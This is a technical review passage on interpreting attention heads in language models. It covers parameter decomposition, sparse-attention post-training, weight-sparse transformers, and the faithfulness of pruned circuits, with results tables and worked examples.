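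Because both pairs share a query part, counting them as two detectors is partly a matter of description. In one head and at one distance, their combined contribution is

$$\big(v_Q^\top x_q\big)\big(a_1 v_{K,1} + a_2 v_{K,2}\big)^\top x_k$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two middle factors. This is a single rank-1 rule with one combined key direction. The two key parts make a difference only because their balance can change between heads and distances.

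The researchers describe the behaviour as detecting grammatical constructions, such as the "it" in "it is unusual", which doesn't refer to anything. "From a linking verb, look for 'it'" is a more accurate description of the pair for "it", because that pair also responds to "It is mine", where "it" does refer to something. The pair can even make a verb late in a text attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence comes from the interaction strengths, the attention patterns and the predicted importance. The researchers don't report removing either pair, though they did so for the previous token.

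### How far to trust the decomposition

The vast majority of attention scores in the layer seem to involve at least one of the two always-active parts. When the query part is always active, the score depends mainly on the key token and its distance, and hardly at all on what the current token is. So the layer's small number of parts doesn't show that VPD could simplify a head whose attention depends on many combinations of query and key, such as the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

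The model also performs worse with only the parts marked as important. Its next-token loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level that the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Nor are the other parts safe to remove in every combination. The more steps the optimiser takes to find a harmful combination, the further the predictions move from the original's:

| Optimiser steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
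|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. Each unused part adds a little noise, which normally cancels out, but an optimiser can keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. They suspect a substantially more robust decomposition is possible, but they don't know how much robustness is needed before explanations of single prompts can be combined into an account of the whole model.

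Training again with a different random seed gives rather different parts. When the researchers matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. The reading directions alone were more consistent, at 0.52, but transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 for a single layer's features. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the three behaviours should still appear in each, even if they are divided among different parts. Tracing the behaviours in a second run would test this.

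Larger models will also be harder to decompose. The paper says that scaling up may require better ways of choosing harmful removals and predicting importance, although in *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post announcing the work, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance already has more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it analyses.

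The researchers haven't systematically studied how parts in different attention layers work together, which matters because even an induction head depends on an earlier head. In the angle-bracket prompt, information that layer 1 had brought to "v" seemed to help activate a query part in layer 2 that looks for opening brackets. This evidence comes from a gradient-based attribution on a single prompt, and such attributions can underestimate an effect when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A more direct test would be to remove the layer-1 parts and measure whether layer 2 still attends to "<".

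## Can a model be trained so that its routing is easier to explain?

VPD and most of the methods before it look for a simpler description of a trained model without changing it. Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to describe, either by removing most of the links between tokens or by setting most of the weights to zero. Both changes make it much easier to trace where information comes from. But the explanations apply to the altered model, and attention in an ordinary model may have different causes.

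### Removing links between tokens

A softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so an ordinary head reads at least a little from every token it can see. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a gate to every query-key pair. The idea comes from SPARTAN, which Barez and colleagues describe as an object-centric world model, meaning a network that predicts how a set of objects will change. For a query vector $\mathbf{q}$ and a key vector $\mathbf{k}$, the gate is open with probability

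$$P(\text{open}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{k}}}$$

If the gate is closed, the head reads nothing from that token. The gates act after the softmax, and the remaining weights aren't rescaled, so they can sum to less than 1.

This changes what an explanation has to cover. In ordinary attention, only the differences between scores matter, whereas the gate depends on the dot product itself. In GPT-2, whose heads have 64 dimensions, the dot product is eight times the attention score. Lowering three scores by the same amount therefore leaves the softmax weights alone but closes gates:

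| Scores | Softmax weights | Chance that each gate is open |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | over 0.99, over 0.99, 0.50 |
| 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.98, 0.02, under 0.01 |

Whether a link exists now depends only on its own score, so QK attribution can explain it without considering the competing tokens. Those tokens still affect the link's weight through the softmax. The gates also let a head read nothing, which would explain why attention sinks largely disappeared. In the altered GPT-2, attention to the beginning-of-text token was about zero from layer 5 onward, while it stayed high in the original.

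Draye and colleagues start from a trained model and train it further to keep as few gates open as possible, on the condition that its next-token loss stays below a chosen target. The strength of the penalty adjusts automatically, rising while the loss is below the target and falling when the loss exceeds it. They did this with GPT-2 and with OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
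|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links that remain | 0.22% | 0.44% |

A head that can attend only to the current and earlier tokens has 2,080 possible links on a 64-token text, so 0.22% leaves about five. In a typical head, most tokens attend to nothing. This sparsity raised perplexity by about 2% in GPT-2 and 5% in OLMo, though OLMo still did about as well as before on a range of standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B, with about 0.4% of its links, found hidden facts as reliably as a dense version.

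The circuits for particular tasks also became smaller. The circuit that accounts for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter when copying a sequence had 61 heads in the original model and nine in the altered one. Across all the tasks, the altered models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links. Some of the drop in links is automatic, because a closed gate can't belong to a circuit, so the drop in heads is better evidence that the computation itself became more concentrated.

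### From "large" to "small"

For the earlier prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', for example, five key-query pairs in the altered GPT-2 carry 80% of the attribution from "large" to "small". All five read from position 5, the word "large", and write to position 8, the final quotation mark. In the original model, it takes more than forty heads to carry the same share.

Draye and colleagues looked more closely at one of the five, a head in layer 8, and traced the features that most affected its query and key:

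| Side | Where the features are | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Query | position 8 | text inside quotation marks |
| Key | position 5 | large sizes and quantities |
| Key | position 3 | comparison and opposition |

The paper's lists of features swap the query and key headings, but its text assigns the features as this report does. The text must be right, because a feature at position 8 can't affect a key at position 5 in a model that only looks backward.

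On this account, an earlier part of the model brings the information about opposites to "large". The head in layer 8 then attends from the open quotation mark to "large", which is marked as a word to reverse, and the head's OV circuit turns "large" into "small".

Draye and colleagues say this agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the match is only partial. Both heads depend on the instruction to reverse, but in Haiku the "opposite" features were on the query side, at the end of the prompt, while here the instruction is on the key side, at the adjective.

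The evidence for this account of the layer-8 head is also weaker than the evidence from Haiku, where Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features and saw the answer change. It consists of attribution scores for one prompt. One could test the account by suppressing the "opposite" features in the key and checking whether the gate closes.

### Training with almost no weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed training more drastically in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Training starts with all the weights and usually reaches its final sparsity halfway through. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron and each entry of a query or key can then read from only a few entries of the residual stream,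 which leaves little room to spread one concept over many entries.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on that task low. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

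1. At the opening mark, the first MLP writes two signals. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it gives the type.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Later tokens attend to the opening mark and copy its type.

The head has 16 dimensions but uses only one of them for this task. The query is about the same positive number $c$ at every token, so the score is

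$$s(q,k) = \frac{c\, k_1}{\sqrt{16}}$$

where $k_1$ is the strength of the quotation-mark signal at the key. The QK circuit therefore amounts to "attend to an opening quotation mark, whatever the current token is". This resembles the GPT-2 head that attends to square brackets because of a bias, and it is about the simplest rule a head can have.

Gao and colleagues checked the simplification on the model's general training text, where fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The constant therefore preserves about four fifths of the query's contribution. The circuit explains which quotation mark the model uses to close a string but not when the model closes it, because the task covers only the choice of mark.

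A second circuit does involve matching. The model uses it to recall whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its type, and a later head attends to that token by matching the name, as an induction head would. The two heads use four query-key dimensions in total, and the researchers describe the circuit as only partly disentangled.

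Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Wider models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" and counts having to train a new model as a downside.

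### When pruning removes the routing

A small circuit can inaccurately describe even the sparse model it came from. The blog post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the main experiments on models trained on simple stories and confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then compares some of those circuits with the full models.

One task is to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the full sparse model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains no query or key parts, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the text. The circuit still gets the right answer because the remaining value parts respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. Someone who trusted this circuit would conclude that the head doesn't select tokens, although selecting the name is an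 important part of what it does.

The same pruning method also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. This circuit reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 parts, compared with about ten for the real pronoun task. In another test, pruning used only sentences about two people of opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

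The post attributes the problem to the pruning, not the sparse training. Its pruning method set removed parts to zero. Gao and colleagues instead set them to their average values, which the post acknowledges may give more faithful circuits. In the comments, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggests removing parts at random or adversarially, as VPD does.

Researchers can also try to explain single weights across all kinds of text, rather than circuits for specific tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when the removal mattered. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a rule that still held on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. They sampled only MLP weights, so the result doesn't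 show whether query and key weights are equally easy to describe.

### Does a dense model attend for the same reasons?

The gates of Draye and colleagues use the same queries and keys as the attention scores, so the penalty acts directly on the QK circuit and, as one should expect, it changed where heads attend. Of the most important heads for two tasks, 40 to 50% were the same in the original and altered GPT-2. Of the individual links, 5 to 10% matched the strongest links of the corresponding original head, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, since they wanted the model to reorganise its computation, but it makes the altered model a poor guide to why a particular head in the original attends to a particular token.

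Comparing models trained separately is harder. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse versions of a transformer to choose steps in simple proofs. They listed the ten most-used heads in a dense version and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero, then measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. Many heads had tied scores. On problems that both models solved, the overlap was 0.67 when the program broke ties by head number, but 0.03 when it broke them at random.

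There is little reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in separately trained models, so this doesn't show that the two models attend for different reasons. In one pair of examples, Sheng and Fu found the same general path in both models, from a small query-key selector through a few value components to the answer, but the components along it differed.

A better test is whether an explanation from the sparse model predicts something new about a dense one. Gao and colleagues have one such result. In their sparse model, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A second head writes "close a nested list" only if this average is high enough to outweigh an attention sink.

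For a given number of open brackets, the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they use the same circuit, since a different way of tracking depth might also get worse with length.

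### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to tie a sparse model to a particular dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and every MLP. The training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

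They then returned to the task of closing a string. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These experiments show that the bridge can locate information the dense model uses. They provide little evidence about the dense model's QK circuits, because the head in the quotation circuit described above copies the quote type but doesn't attend because of it. A more relevant test would remove the signal that detects a quotation mark, translate that change through the bridge, and check whether heads in the dense model stop attending to the opening mark.

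### Many features in one link

Removing links makes it much easier to find the heads worth explaining. In ten attribution graphs of GPT-2, Draye and colleagues needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16 times fewer key-query pairs to account for 90% of an edge. Because a closed gate contributes exactly zero, analysing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

But the score of a surviving link is still a sum over pairs of features. The penalty counts open gates, and each open gate adds the same amount to it whether the gate's score depends on one pair or a thousand. Five features on each side of the layer-8 head already make 25 pairs. The penalty also doesn't stop a head from being polysemantic, because its gates can open for one job in one text and for an unrelated job in another.

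Weight sparsity reduces the number of directions that a query or key reads, which is why one dimension was enough for quotation marks. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several parts that also did other things. Some signals in the keys grew steadily through the text, which makes heads attend more to recent tokens, so knowing whether such a signal is on or off isn't enough to explain the attention score.

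Sparse models may be more useful for testing interpretability methods than for replacing ordinary models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model in which only eight neurons per MLP layer are active at a time, so that the true units of each MLP layer are known. Transcoders recovered those units considerably better than sparse autoencoders did. The model can't be used to test QK attribution because its attention layers are ordinary. A model whose query and key features were known equally well could be used for this, and would provide the trusted reference that most dictionaries for attention lack.
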